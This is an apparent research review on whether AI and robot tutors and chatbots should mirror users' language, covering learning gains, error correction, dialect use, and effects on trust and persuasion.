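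The third robot, Emma, mirrored loudness as well as pitch. Forty-eight children aged 12 to 14 each taught one of three versions: one that kept to the task, one that mirrored them without social talk, and one that did both. By chance, the task-only group started with much higher scores (48%, against 28% and 29%). After adjustment for this, the mirroring-only group learned least, with an average final score of 42%, against 52% for the task-only group and 58% for the group with both. The gap between 42% and 58% was significant, so social talk helped when the robot was mirroring. No group had social talk without mirroring, so the experiment can't show whether mirroring added anything to social talk.

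Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019), in *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory*, suspected that a livelier voice might explain Lubold's results. Synthetic speech can sound flat, and changing its pitch adds variety, which may hold a child's attention whether or not the pitch matches the child's. They therefore used recorded human speech for their robot, Tega, in every condition.

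The experiment involved 86 children aged 3 to 8. For about half of them, software adjusted Tega's pitch and speaking rate towards the child's. For these same children, an operator in the room also made Tega louder and livelier if the child was outgoing and quieter if the child was shy. Separately, about half of the 86 children heard a "backstory", in which the experimenter and the robot explained that Tega had trouble hearing. This 2×2 design gave four groups. Tega chatted with each child and told a story containing six unusual words, such as *crag* and *gopher*. The child then retold the story and picked a picture for each word.

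Children with the mirroring robot recognised fewer of the words (p = 0.022). This result is hard to interpret because 84% of the children recognised five or six of the words, and there was no test beforehand to show which words they already knew. In the retellings, however, children who had both mirroring and the backstory used more of the target words than any other group. Only 15 children in that group gave a usable retelling, and mirroring without the backstory brought no such benefit.

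In *Pitch it right*, Molenaar, Soliño Fernández and colleagues (2021) used a robot to teach English words to schoolchildren learning English as a foreign language. Average scores rose from 43% to 75% in the group whose robot kept its own pitch, and from 46% to 59% in the group whose robot moved its pitch towards the child's. Each group had 15 children, and the effect of mirroring was not statistically significant.

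The table compares groups that differed only in whether the robot mirrored them. For the first three robots it gives the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved:

gain = (final score − first score) / (1 − first score)

A student who goes from 40% to 70% has made 30 of a possible 60 points, a gain of 0.5.

| Robot | Without mirroring | With mirroring | Difference |
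|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn (both social) | 0.50 | 0.56 | Not significant |
| Nico (both social) | 0.15 | 0.23 | Not significant (p = 0.6) |
| Emma (neither social) | 0.31 | 0.04 | Not significant (p = 0.08) |
| Tega (with and without backstory) | More words recognised | Fewer words recognised | Significant (p = 0.022) |
| Molenaar and colleagues' robot | 43% to 75% | 46% to 59% | Not significant |

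None of these comparisons shows a significant benefit from mirroring, and three of the five favor not mirroring. But the groups were too small to rule out a benefit. With 24 students in each group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger, which is very large for a change in tone. The sessions were also short, at most an hour and a half including tests.

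### Comprehension, rapport or a tutor who listens

Mirroring could help students by making explanations easier to follow, building rapport, or showing that the tutor has taken in what they said. Lubold and Kory-Westlund both started from the idea that a student who feels connected to a robot will try harder and learn more.

The results give little evidence that rapport helps students learn. Children rated their rapport with all three versions of Nico about equally, and those who reported more rapport did not learn more. Children reported more rapport with Emma when it combined mirroring with social talk than when it only mirrored, but their ratings were unrelated to their final scores. With Quinn, women reported more rapport than men but did not learn significantly more. Children smiled and laughed more when Tega mirrored them, but they did not feel closer to it and recognised fewer words.

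Some evidence points the other way. Children who felt closer to Tega used more of its target words when they retold the story, but older children felt closer to Tega, so age may explain part of this. Children also used more friendly language with the two social versions of Nico than with the task-only one, and Lubold treats such language as a sign of rapport. Most of it consisted of *we* and *let's*, though, and the social robot said *we* where the task-only robot said *I*, so the children may simply have picked up its wording. Rapport may need more than one short session to affect learning.

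The robot experiments barely test the comprehension pathway, because a change of pitch doesn't make the words of an explanation more familiar. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Ward and Litman, in which students read a text after using ITSPOKE. One version repeated its terms and spelled out the links between sentences, as in "one object exerts a force on a second object". The other used less connected wording, such as "another object", and left more for the reader to infer. According to Litman, students generally learned more from the first version, although some subgroups did better with the second. Consistent wording can therefore help, but the repeated words were the text's own, so the experiment didn't test whether a tutor should adopt a student's words, such as *ball* instead of *projectile*.

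The mathematics study gives only limited support to the comprehension pathway. French and colleagues suggest that tutors may match students' phrasing to spare them from having to process unfamiliar language. But the tutors reused stronger students' words more than those of weaker students, who presumably needed the help more. Familiar grammar should also make sentences easier to process, yet grammatical similarity between tutor and student did not predict growth.

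The tutoring data fit somewhat better with the idea that a tutor who listens helps students learn. Teachers use the term *uptake* for building on a student's contribution, as the tutor did with the square root, and this often involves repeating the student's words. French and colleagues suggest that reusing words may be a sign of such teaching. Lubold and colleagues cite a study by Sinha and Cassell of pairs of children, aged 13 on average, who tutored each other. The child who drew the partner's speech towards their own learned more. This could be because having a responsive partner helps, or because the more capable child led the conversation.

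Interviews with some of Quinn's students offer another hint. Some who used the social robot without pitch mirroring complained that it "didn't really seem to listen". Those whose robot also matched their pitch tended to like its responses, although both versions made the same kinds of remark. Only 14 of the students interviewed had used either version, and the impression that the robot listened well did not lead to better scores.

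Copying a student's words may achieve little by itself if the benefit comes from listening. Suppose a student says, "The ball slows down because gravity keeps tugging at it." A tutor could reuse the student's words and build on the idea by replying, "Yes, gravity keeps tugging at it, so what does the tugging do at the top?" A second tutor could build on the same idea in different words: "Yes, the downward force is constant, so what is its effect at maximum height?" A third could only repeat the words: "Gravity keeps tugging at it. Now try question four." An experiment comparing all three kinds of reply could separate the two effects. If familiar wording matters, students should learn more from the first tutor than from the second. If building on the student's idea matters, they should learn more from either of those than from the third.

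### What trials of AI tutors leave open

None of the robot experiments tested a tutor that adapted its words to the student. Quinn and Nico chose replies by matching patterns in what the student said, and Tega's operator triggered recorded lines. A tutor built on a language model can rephrase a whole explanation in the student's vocabulary, which could help or harm learning in ways that a change of pitch could not.

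Trials that compare a mirroring tutor with a textbook, an ordinary class or no help at all cannot isolate the effect of mirroring. They measure the combined effect of everything the tutor offers, including instant feedback, extra practice and answers to follow-up questions. If students learn more, the mirroring may have helped, made no difference or held them back a little. Comparing two different models has the same problem, because one may also be more accurate or better at giving hints.

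Researchers could instead check whether the students whom the tutor mirrored most in a single trial also learned most, but mirroring might not be the cause. A student who writes full explanations gives the tutor more words to reuse than one who types "idk", and probably learns more anyway. The mathematics study has the same problem.

A direct test would randomly assign students to two versions of one tutor. Both would give the same explanations, hints and questions, but only one would put them in the student's words. Telling a model to match the student might not create that difference. Kou and colleagues found that such an instruction barely changed a small model's replies to some varieties of English. In the ChatGPT logs, models reused their users' nouns anyway. So researchers would need to measure how much each version mirrored its students.

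They would also have to keep the two versions equally easy to read. They would need to word the final test carefully too, because questions in textbook language could favour students whose tutor had used it, even if both groups understood the physics equally well.

Such a trial might have to be very large. If the association in the mathematics study is entirely causal, raising a tutor's reuse of words by one standard deviation improves growth by 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% probability would take about 4,400 students in each group. A widely used tutoring service could supply that many, but a single school could not.

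## When should a tutor not talk like its student?

Mirroring can be the wrong choice in particular lessons even if it helps students on average. A physics student who writes *force* for *momentum* needs the correct term, and someone learning English needs to hear words and grammar they can't yet produce. A student who speaks African American English, by contrast, has made no mistake, but may not want a machine to imitate their dialect.

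### The right idea in the wrong word

Suppose a truck and a bicycle are rolling along at the same speed, and a student writes, "The truck is harder to stop because it has more force." The student has noticed something true. But what the truck has more of is momentum, its mass multiplied by its velocity, whereas a force is a push or pull that something else exerts on it. At 5 metres per second, a 10,000-kilogram truck has a momentum of 50,000 kg·m/s, and a 100-kilogram bicycle and rider have 500. A formula connects the two quantities:

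average force = change in momentum / time taken

Stopping the truck in 10 seconds therefore takes 5,000 newtons, compared with 50 for the bicycle. The student's word is fine in casual talk, but it becomes confusing when the class considers a truck moving at a steady speed, which has a large momentum even though the forces on it add up to zero.

A tutor could copy the student's wording and say, "Yes, the truck is harder to stop because it has more force." The student would follow this easily but wrongly conclude that *force* was the right word.

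A tutor could instead correct the student by saying, "No, the correct term is momentum." This gives the student the word without explaining it, and the "No" might make the student doubt that the truck is harder to stop.

Or the tutor could restate the idea with the correct term: "Yes, the truck is harder to stop because it has more momentum, which is mass times velocity. The force comes from the brakes." This changes only one word of the student's explanation, so the student can see which part was wrong. It also shows what *force* means. But the student may hear "Yes" and miss the change. The tutor could check by asking what would happen to the truck's momentum if it dropped half its load.

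Word overlap with the student's message is 0.92 for the copying reply, 0.55 for the restatement and 0.33 for the bare correction. A system that maximised overlap would choose the copying reply, which teaches the mistake. A developer who wanted restatements would have to exempt technical terms from mirroring, and the tutor would have to recognise when a student had misused one.

### How language models respond to mistakes

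Teachers call this kind of reply restating or revoicing. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compares replies by expert tutors, novice tutors and seven language models to the same mistakes in about 300 school mathematics conversations. Human annotators had rated whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and told the student what to do next. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, estimated how likely each reply was to be a restatement.

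All seven models and the novices restated less than the experts did. Among replies to the same mistake, those that restated more received higher ratings. In the paper's first version, restating had the largest coefficient of any feature (0.78). The coefficient fell to 0.35 in a revision that used a new classifier and added a teaching move, so the direction of the association is more certain than its size.

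The classifier also counted a broad range of sentences as restating. It gave a very high score to "Actually, the correct product of 7 multiplied by 60 is 420, not 520," which is closer to the bare correction about momentum than to the restatement. When Abdulsalam and Aroyehun tested the new classifier on labelled lessons, about four in ten of the sentences it flagged as restating were something else.

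The models' replies were longer and more polite than the experts', and used more varied vocabulary. The ratings had no clear link to length, but were lower for more polite replies. One reply with a near-maximum politeness score praised the student for summarising the lesson and offered to review any questions, without mentioning a mistake.

The models' replies were also harder to read, according to the Flesch Reading Ease formula:

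score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. "Gravity makes the ball slow down on the way up" scores about 95, and "Gravity causes deceleration of the projectile during its ascent" scores about 10. The sentences are almost the same length, so nearly all of the difference in score comes from the second one's longer words.

The models' low readability may come partly from their instructions, since the sample prompt in the paper asks for a reply of at most one sentence. Joining two ten-word sentences into one lowers the readability score by about 10 points with no other change, and one model wrote a sentence of more than 90 words. Readability had no detectable association with the ratings, but the annotators are adults, and a child might have more trouble with a 90-word sentence. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are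 well behind current ones, and nobody measured whether students learned from the replies.

### Language that a learner can't yet produce

A language tutor should not mirror its student's errors, because wording is what the student is trying to learn. Suppose a learner of English writes, "Yesterday I go to beach with my friend." A tutor that mirrored this closely would reply, "You go to beach? What you do there?" and reinforce the learner's errors. A better reply is "You went to the beach with your friend! What did you do when you got there?" It keeps the topic and most of the vocabulary, but changes *go* to *went*, adds the missing *the*, and asks a slightly harder question.

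In *Does Ability Affect Alignment in Second Language Tutorial Dialogue?*, Sinclair, Lopez and colleagues (2018) studied how this balance changes as learners improve. They analysed 118 English conversations between tutors and learners, recorded at four stages over three years. For each word, excluding function words such as *the*, they checked whether any form of it had appeared in the previous 85 words and who had said it.

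The strongest effect was that students repeated their tutors. In one conversation, the tutor asks how many beds are in the student's room. The student answers "two", the tutor expands this to "two beds", and the student repeats "two beds". Learners understand more words than they can produce, and a word the tutor has just used is easier to produce. Tutors repeated their students too, but selectively. When the same student says "his friend" and then falls back on Spanish with *algúns amigos* ("some friends"), the tutor repeats *friend* but not the Spanish.

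Tutors repeated *themselves* most with beginners. As learners advanced, repetition between tutor and learner became stronger in both directions and more equal, as in telephone conversations between fluent speakers. Sinclair and colleagues take this to mean that beginners are often unable to align. If so, a beginner who doesn't pick up a tutor's words may be unable to, and the tutor should not assume that the beginner prefers other words.

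Sinclair and colleagues also argue that tutors must sometimes diverge from learners in order to correct and stretch them. Their study assumed this and did not test it, because they did not count corrections. They also did not compare the conversations with shuffled ones, so shared topics and small vocabularies may explain some of the repetition.

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with an expert's help. On this view, the tutor's language should contain a few new things that the learner can work out from the rest. "How did you while away the hours by the shore?" has too many new things for our beach-goer. A tutor that builds a profile from a learner's messages, as Ostrand and Berger propose, would record only what the learner can produce, so it should treat that record as a starting point and speak a little above it.

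Native speakers often adapt their language to learners to be understood, which can keep the learners from reaching a native level, according to Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Straßmann and Krämer (2016) in *Linguistic alignment with artificial entities in the context of second language acquisition*. They tested whether artificial tutors could do better by giving learners good language to copy. In two experiments, with 130 and 85 non-native speakers, the learners copied the tutors' words and grammar but showed no significant short-term learning. Repeating a word in conversation is therefore weak evidence that a learner has acquired it.

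A teacher can instruct a language model to work at a student's level. Stilerman, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Must Forget to Teach Effectively*, describe tutors they built for students of premodern Japanese. They instruct the model to judge the student's proficiency, adjust the difficulty of its *questions* to match, and give hints about word forms instead of corrections. Another of their tools plays an eleventh-century court lady, a role that would be pointless if she picked up the students' modern speech. The paper reports no measure of learning. But such instructions seem necessary, since it cites another project in which students found that a model's vocabulary and grammar didn't match their level.

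### A classmate who speaks the child's dialect

African American English has its own consistent grammar. For example, "I be walking" describes a habit, like "I usually walk" in standard English. A child who uses this grammar while explaining an experiment has made no scientific mistake, so the argument for correcting a student's use of *force* doesn't apply. Justine Cassell, a sociolinguist at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Hechinger Report that teachers often tell such children to "say it right" and then never answer their question.

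In an experiment published in 2013, Cassell, Samantha Finkelstein and colleagues tested the opposite approach. Third-grade speakers of African American English heard recordings from Alex, an animated character whose race and gender were deliberately unclear. The researchers told the children that a child across Pittsburgh had chosen Alex as an avatar. Alex first chatted about itself and then talked through a science task. One group heard only African American English, another heard only standard English, and a third heard African American English in the chat and standard English for the science task.

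The children reasoned best about science, for example by using data to support a hypothesis, when Alex used African American English throughout. In *Investigating the Impact of Designing and Implementing Culturally Aligned Technological Systems* (2015), Finkelstein reports an average advantage of two standard deviations over standard English. An effect that large would place the average child in one group above about 98% of the other, far more than changes in a tutor's language usually achieve. The size of the effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The experiment measured how children talked right after hearing an example, so it doesn't show that they remembered more science later.

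According to Cassell, speaking standard English used up attention the children needed for the science. Children who heard the standard version spoke slowly and over-carefully, which acoustic analysis linked to mental effort. The project's own page, *Scaffolding Science Achievement in a Culturally Diverse Classroom*, leaves open whether the dialect was easier to process or made the children feel closer to Alex. The mixed recording had the friendly chat in dialect and the science in standard English, but the children did best when both were in dialect. That fits easier processing slightly better, although the sudden switch to standard English could also have weakened the rapport.

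These children still have to use standard English in school, and Alex could help with that by *not* mirroring them. In an earlier version, Alex spoke African American English while playing and switched to standard English to practise a science presentation. Finkelstein, Ogan and colleagues (2015) report in *Alex* that the children switched too, even more than they did with human classmates. One teacher who had worked with Cassell stopped telling pupils to "speak right" and began asking for their "school English", which presents standard English as suited to certain occasions without calling the dialect wrong.

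### Adults who hear their own dialect from a machine

Adults have been less enthusiastic. For *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could answer alone or accept help from what they took to be a language model. One model offered help in standard English and the other in the participant's own variety.

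The table shows differences in standard deviations, for the roughly 400 people in each group who noticed which variety each model was using.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the model's help | Standard higher (0.12) | No significant difference |
| Trust | Standard higher (0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Standard higher (0.20) | No significant difference |
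| Frustration | Standard lower (0.21) | Standard lower (0.25) |
| Sense of connection | No significant difference | Slang higher (0.23) |
| Overall preference | Standard (0.44) | No significant difference |

Most of the differences are small, and opinions varied within each group. "Her answers felt more like me talking," wrote one speaker of African American English, while another thought the dialect sounded like a joke. Some people enjoyed the queer slang, including being called "diva", but others found it exaggerated, and one pointed out that "even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly."

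The model in the experiment used a dialect but did not mirror its users, who only clicked buttons and so gave it no language to respond to. GPT-4 had written the phrases in advance, imitating celebrities such as RuPaul for the slang, and the offers of help did not include the actual answers. A tutor that picked up a few features from a student's messages might seem less like a caricature.

Too much dialect seems to make matters worse. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), which tested chatbots with African American dialect and voices, adding an accent improved ratings modestly. But the chatbots with the heaviest dialect were rated worst on every measure and especially likely to offend, probably because so many of their pronunciations were altered. The study suggests adapting turn by turn to the user's own speech, which requires a system to recognise the dialect. Finkelstein and colleagues' detector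 classified 71.4% of test sentences correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and all the sentences came from one professional actor. A tutor with that error rate might address some children in a dialect they don't speak.

### Inclusion and mockery

The case for using dialect starts from the fact that standard English is also a dialect, so children who speak it at home get a tutor that talks like them by default. Cassell argues that technology described as "culture free" carries the dominant culture. If her account of the Alex results is right, a tutor that answers everyone in standard English may give some children extra work.

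Critics reply that a machine has no right to use African American English. Basoah and colleagues suggest that speakers see the dialect as part of an identity that a model can't share, and so find even a good imitation inappropriate. One participant especially disliked the idea if the programmer wasn't Black. Such suspicions have a history. Cassell recalls an older mathematics program whose Black tutor wore gold chains and low-slung trousers.

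*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025), however, found that Black Americans judged models' African American English to be as authentic as transcribed speech, and neither mocking nor offensive. The 228 participants did not know whether a person or a model had written the endings of the passages they judged. The models had real examples to imitate and were continuing someone else's words, whereas in Basoah and colleagues' experiment the model addressed the participant directly. People may accept a passage as authentic dialect and still object when a chatbot speaks to them that way.

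Imitating a student's dialect to include them can also reinforce stereotypes. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's ordinary replies to less prestigious varieties of English were 25% more demeaning and 19% more stereotyping than its replies to standard varieties. Asking it to imitate the user's style made its replies to the less prestigious varieties a further 10% more stereotyping, and raters thought it understood the messages less well. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current models. But they show that a tutor can treat dialect speakers badly in standard English too, so understanding and respecting a student's dialect matters whichever variety the tutor uses to reply.

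Letting users choose answers part of the objection. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans about seven situations, including an educational avatar. Across all seven, most wanted either standard English or an option to switch, and relatively few wanted the system to detect their dialect and adapt automatically. The adults' stated preferences don't contradict the Alex experiment, which scored children's reasoning. A sensible default is a tutor that understands dialect, never marks it as a scientific error, and speaks it only when the student asks.

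For young children, though, adults would probably control the setting. Teachers told Finkelstein that they would be very uncomfortable using a system like Alex, no matter how much it helped students learn, and some schools refused to let Cassell in after she explained the research.

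## Does mirroring make people trust a system more?

People often find a system easier to talk to when it mirrors their language, but there is little evidence that they trust it more. Most experiments on this took place outside education, with chatbots and voice agents that helped adults choose a film, plan a trip or pass the time.

### Less effort for the user

Spillner and Wenig asked 75 people to use Konrad, their cinema chatbot, to find a film to watch. Equal numbers used each of its three versions. The participants, mostly students and researchers at the University of Bremen, thought they were testing the chatbot's quality. Afterwards they rated their workload on 100-point scales, where lower is better, and their engagement on a 5-point scale.

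| Average rating | Fixed wording | User's words | User's words and sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 45.6 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| Effort | 55.8 | 39.2 | 41.6 |
| Frustration | 54.6 | 36.2 | 38.2 |
| Engagement | 2.71 | 3.04 | 2.94 |

Compared with fixed wording, adopting the user's words significantly reduced effort and frustration and raised engagement. Also copying their sentence structure significantly reduced overall workload. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since each group had only 25 people.

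However, the three groups gave Konrad similar ratings for friendliness, politeness, naturalness and knowledge of films. Spillner and Wenig doubt that mirroring caused the rise in engagement, because engagement did not increase with the measured similarity between chatbot and user. The mirroring versions also gave more varied and informal replies, which may have been more engaging. Workload fell as similarity in wording rose, though the correlation was modest (−0.32).

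Shen and Wang, of Xi'an Jiaotong University, found that mirroring improved people's experience of a task but did little to make them like a computer more. Participants and a partner took turns naming and matching pictures by text. The partner was always a program, but some participants believed it was a person. The program either repeated the participant's words or deliberately chose different ones. When it repeated their words, participants rated its responses as more accurate and the task as less demanding, whatever they believed about the partner. Those who thought it was a person also liked it more and found it less annoying, but these two effects were negligible among those who thought it was a computer. This counts against the social account's prediction that users will like a program for mirroring them.

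The higher ratings for accuracy may be correct rather than a sign that mirroring misled people. Someone who calls a picture a *bench* has probably chosen the name that fits it best, so a partner who calls it a *seat* may be less accurate.

*Exploring lexical alignment for understandable information from trusted healthcare chatbots* tested a chatbot that used participants' preferred terms in its answers to 12 people and did not adapt to 12 others. The first group found its language less difficult but did not understand or trust the chatbot significantly more. Participants based their trust mainly on the sources the chatbot used.

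### Ratings of trust

People who trust each other often use similar language. *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues, 2019) cites research on text chat in which pairs who trusted each other more also repeated more shared terms, although sharing negative words was associated with less trust. This doesn't show that repetition creates trust, since people may talk more alike because they already trust each other.

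Some earlier work suggests a similar link for machines. *Can I Trust the Spoken Dialogue System* (Linnemann and Jucks, 2018) asks whether people trust a spoken system because it uses their words, and later researchers cite it as initial evidence that they do. *Identifying Entrainment in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Chen, Kim and colleagues) cites a positive link between entrainment and trust in animated avatars.

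Hoegen and colleagues tested whether mirroring increased trust in a voice agent. Thirty people each talked to the agent for about 18 minutes on everyday subjects, such as planning a trip to London. For half of them, the agent favoured whichever of its ten most likely replies were closest to the user's speech in length, repetition and use of pronouns. It also followed changes in the user's pitch, loudness and speaking rate. Average trust did not differ significantly between the matching agent and the ordinary one (p = 0.22).

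Hoegen and colleagues then divided the participants by how they described their own conversational style, using a scheme from the linguist Deborah Tannen. "High consideration" speakers pause longer and hesitate more, while "high involvement" speakers talk faster, speak louder and talk over other people. The 14 high-consideration participants gave the matching agent an average of 4.56 for trust and the ordinary agent 3.60. The 16 high-involvement participants gave the matching agent 4.30 and the ordinary agent 4.36.

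Hoegen and colleagues had predicted that matching would matter more to high-consideration speakers, so the result is more credible than if they had found it by searching through subgroups. But only five of those speakers used the ordinary agent, and the difference between the two kinds of speaker was not itself significant (p = 0.079). In their abstract, Hoegen and colleagues report the effect on high-consideration speakers without mentioning that there was no significant effect overall. Spillner and Wenig overstate the result by citing the study as showing that users in general found the matching agent more trustworthy.

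Aneja, McDuff and colleagues (2019) warn in *Designing Style Matching Conversational Agents* that if a user becomes angry with the agent, matching the angry speech may increase the anger. Matching also made no significant difference to how likeable, intelligent or humanlike people found their voice agent. A second experiment, also with 30 people, used an agent with an animated face. People found its non-verbal behaviour more convincing when it copied their expressions and conversational style (4.33 against 2.21 out of 7), but two disliked having their expressions copied.

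In a bachelor's thesis, *Why Are You Arguing With Me?*, McMahon (2026) tested chatbots built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each of 20 participants debated three topics with a chatbot that matched their language and three with one that avoided matching it. Participants found the matching chatbot's arguments easier to understand (4.00 against 3.16 out of 5) and its conversations less mentally demanding (2.11 against 2.74). They also trusted it slightly more (3.08 against 2.79), but this difference was not significant. The other chatbot could pose as an analyst or a policy adviser and tended to use more complex words, so its difficult vocabulary may explain the results better than any benefit of mirroring.

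These experiments were too small to rule out a useful effect on trust. Hoegen and colleagues had 15 people in each group, which gave them a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was about one standard deviation or larger.

Interviews suggest that people value a system that changes its style when they ask. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who used chatbots for emotional support, participants said a chatbot's ability to follow their instructions was an important reason to trust it. One user asked a chatbot to talk more conversationally, and it did. The chatbots also mirrored users without being asked, for example by answering *lol* with *LOL*, but trust in a system that follows instructions is not evidence that unrequested mirroring builds trust.

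### A companion that adapted and pleased people less

The largest of these experiments, reported in *The Adaptation Paradox* by T. James Brandt and Cecilia Xi Wang, found that people preferred the version with no instruction to adapt. In the experiment, 162 adults in the United States chatted for ten minutes with Kagami, a companion chatbot built on GPT-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model. Brandt and Wang had predicted that the adaptive version would do better, and they preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

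The static version had a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the adaptive version, software counted function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction about tone. If the user seemed informal and sociable, for example, the model might be instructed to be casual and friendly. Participants did not know which version they had. The experiment also varied whether users could choose or design a picture for the chatbot.

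People were less satisfied with the adaptive version than with the static one (d = 0.35, where d is the difference in standard deviations) and found it less personal and less humanlike. They even rated it lower for adapting to the way they talked, at 3.74 out of 5 against 4.14 for the static version (d = 0.48). The difference in trust narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

The result for satisfaction (p = 0.009) is less certain than it looks, because it was one of seven main outcomes, any of which could have looked significant by chance. Brandt and Wang corrected for multiple comparisons in a secondary analysis, but not in their main one. The same correction would leave none of the seven main outcomes significant. The separate result for perceived adaptiveness is stronger (p = 0.003).

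Average language style matching did not differ significantly between the adaptive and static versions, but the static version's score fell over the conversation while the adaptive version's held steadier. The difference in trend was 0.006 per turn, or about 0.09 over a typical conversation of 15 turns. Since the averages were similar, the static version probably matched its users at least as well as the adaptive version did near the start.

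Brandt and Wang suggest that users notice when a chatbot's style keeps changing, but not that it is matching their own. People expect a conversation partner to have a stable character, so a companion that sounds formal in one reply and slangy in the next may seem incoherent. *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (Brandt, 2025) gives the example of a user who starts formally and then writes, "lol ok nvm. u good?" A chatbot that mirrors this fully might reply, "yo im good! just chillin. wassup with u?"

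Brandt tested whether a chatbot could adapt more smoothly by running the users' messages through several rules for choosing its style. A rule that copied each message's style switched between formal, neutral and informal in 25% of replies. Another rule blended the user's style with the chatbot's previous style and limited how much the style could change at once, which reduced the switches to 9%. Tests in which GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the replies showed the same trade-off, with a steadier style that matched the user's less closely. Nobody chatted with the smoother versions and rated them, so it is unknown whether people would like them more.

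The evidence that instability caused the low ratings also has a gap. Instability can explain them only if the adaptive version's replies varied more than the static version's. Brandt's simulation gives the static version a perfect score for stability because it assumes a style that never changes, but a real chatbot's style varies even when its instructions stay the same. Brandt and Wang asked participants whether the chatbot's style was consistent, which would have been a useful check, but they do not report the answers.

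### Other explanations for the low ratings

The static version may have mirrored its users too. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* found that ChatGPT mirrors people without being asked, and cites similar findings for GPT-4o. If GPT-4.1-nano does the same, the experiment compared ordinary mirroring with ordinary mirroring plus a stream of changing instructions. The results would then be evidence against adding those instructions, but could not show that mirroring is worse than no mirroring. The similar average matching scores fit this explanation.

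The adaptation method was also crude. How often someone uses pronouns or articles is a poor guide to the tone they want from a companion, and a small model may exaggerate an instruction to be casual. A more capable model that adapted directly to the conversation might do better.

The instructions may also have differed in warmth. According to Brandt, both versions shared a basic description of a friendly companion, but the static version was also instructed to keep its own "consistent, friendly style". The adaptive version's extra instructions depended on the user, so someone who typed short, flat messages may have received flatter replies. People may simply have preferred the friendlier companion.

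That could also explain why they thought the static version adapted more. Someone who enjoys a conversation may agree that the chatbot "adapted to the way I was talking" because it seemed attentive, without comparing its style with their own.

The short exposure is a weaker explanation for the low ratings. It would better explain why mirroring failed to help than why it made people less satisfied, and Konrad's users reported benefits after an average of only 17 turns. Still, ten minutes is too little time to show how trust develops over weeks, and people might get used to a companion's changes in style or grow tired of them.

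A further experiment could separate the effect of matching from the effect of instability by including a chatbot that adapts to *another* participant's messages. Its style would change as often as the mirroring version's but would not match the person using it. If instability is the problem, people should dislike both versions about equally, and making the changes more gradual should improve the ratings of both. If people dislike being copied, they should rate only the mirroring version poorly.

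### When more trust is a problem

Even if mirroring makes people trust a system more, that may not be good for them. Trust is a user's attitude, whereas trustworthiness depends on how the system performs. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also separates trust from reliance, which is what people do with a system's advice, and notes that appropriate reliance depends on how accurate the advice is. A user's trust is well calibrated when their beliefs about the system's accuracy are correct.

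Suppose a physics tutor gets 70% of answers right, and a student knows this. Checking an answer takes one minute and catches any mistake, but the student later loses four minutes to each unnoticed mistake. Over 100 answers, a student who checks nothing loses 120 minutes to 30 mistakes. Checking every answer takes 100 minutes, so the student checks them all.

The company then makes the tutor mirror its students' language, without making it any more accurate. The student now believes 85% of the tutor's answers are right, so she expects only 15 mistakes and stops checking, hoping to save 40 minutes. The tutor still makes 30 mistakes, so she loses 20 minutes instead.

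The same increase in trust would help a student who underestimated the tutor. If the tutor was 90% accurate but the student believed it was 70% accurate, the student would spend 100 minutes checking for mistakes that would otherwise have wasted only 40. Raising the student's estimate to 85% would save an hour. Mirroring therefore worsens calibration when people trust a system about the right amount or too much, but can improve it when they trust the system too little.

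Mirroring could still make it harder to choose between systems. Suppose the student compares the tutor that is 70% accurate, but seems 85% accurate because it mirrors, with a plain-speaking tutor that is 80% accurate and seems so. The student would choose the mirroring tutor, even though it is less accurate.

Reusing someone's words might justify some extra trust if it shows that the system has understood the question, though it can still get the answer wrong.

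Evidence is mixed on whether mirroring makes a system *seem* more accurate. It had this effect in Shen and Wang's picture game, but Konrad's users thought all three versions were about equally knowledgeable, even though the chatbot mishandled 23% of their messages.

The evidence is clearer that conversational language in general increases trust. In *Chat but Verify*, a preregistered experiment with 477 people, an AI assistant gave out misinformation in a style that was either more or less conversational. People trusted the more conversational assistant more, apparently because it seemed less like a machine that couldn't make judgements or recognise emotions. Those who used a verification feature found the information less credible. The experiment did not test mirroring, but a system that mirrors a chatty user will also sound more conversational.

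None of the mirroring experiments tested whether people accepted more wrong answers from a system that talked as they did. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same mix of right and wrong answers, mirroring the user's style for only one group, and comparing how many mistakes each group caught. If mirroring only made the answers easier to understand, people might catch more mistakes with it.

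## Does mirroring make a system more persuasive?

There is no good evidence that mirroring makes a language model more persuasive. The best-known experiments on AI persuasion tested other things, such as tailoring arguments to a reader's age and politics. Two student theses come closest to testing mirroring, and neither found a benefit.

### Tips, head movements and negotiations

In a 2003 study by Rick van Baaren and colleagues, waitresses earned larger tips when they repeated customers' orders exactly. Tips are stronger evidence than ratings of how much customers liked the waitress, because tipping involves real money. But the customers had already decided what to order, so the repetition did not persuade them to buy anything. It also assured them that the waitress had heard correctly, which may itself have led them to tip more.

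In 2005, Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee reported that an animated character in virtual reality was more persuasive when it copied people's head movements. McMahon credits this result to an earlier paper on mimicry between people, and suggests that copying posture may work differently from copying language.

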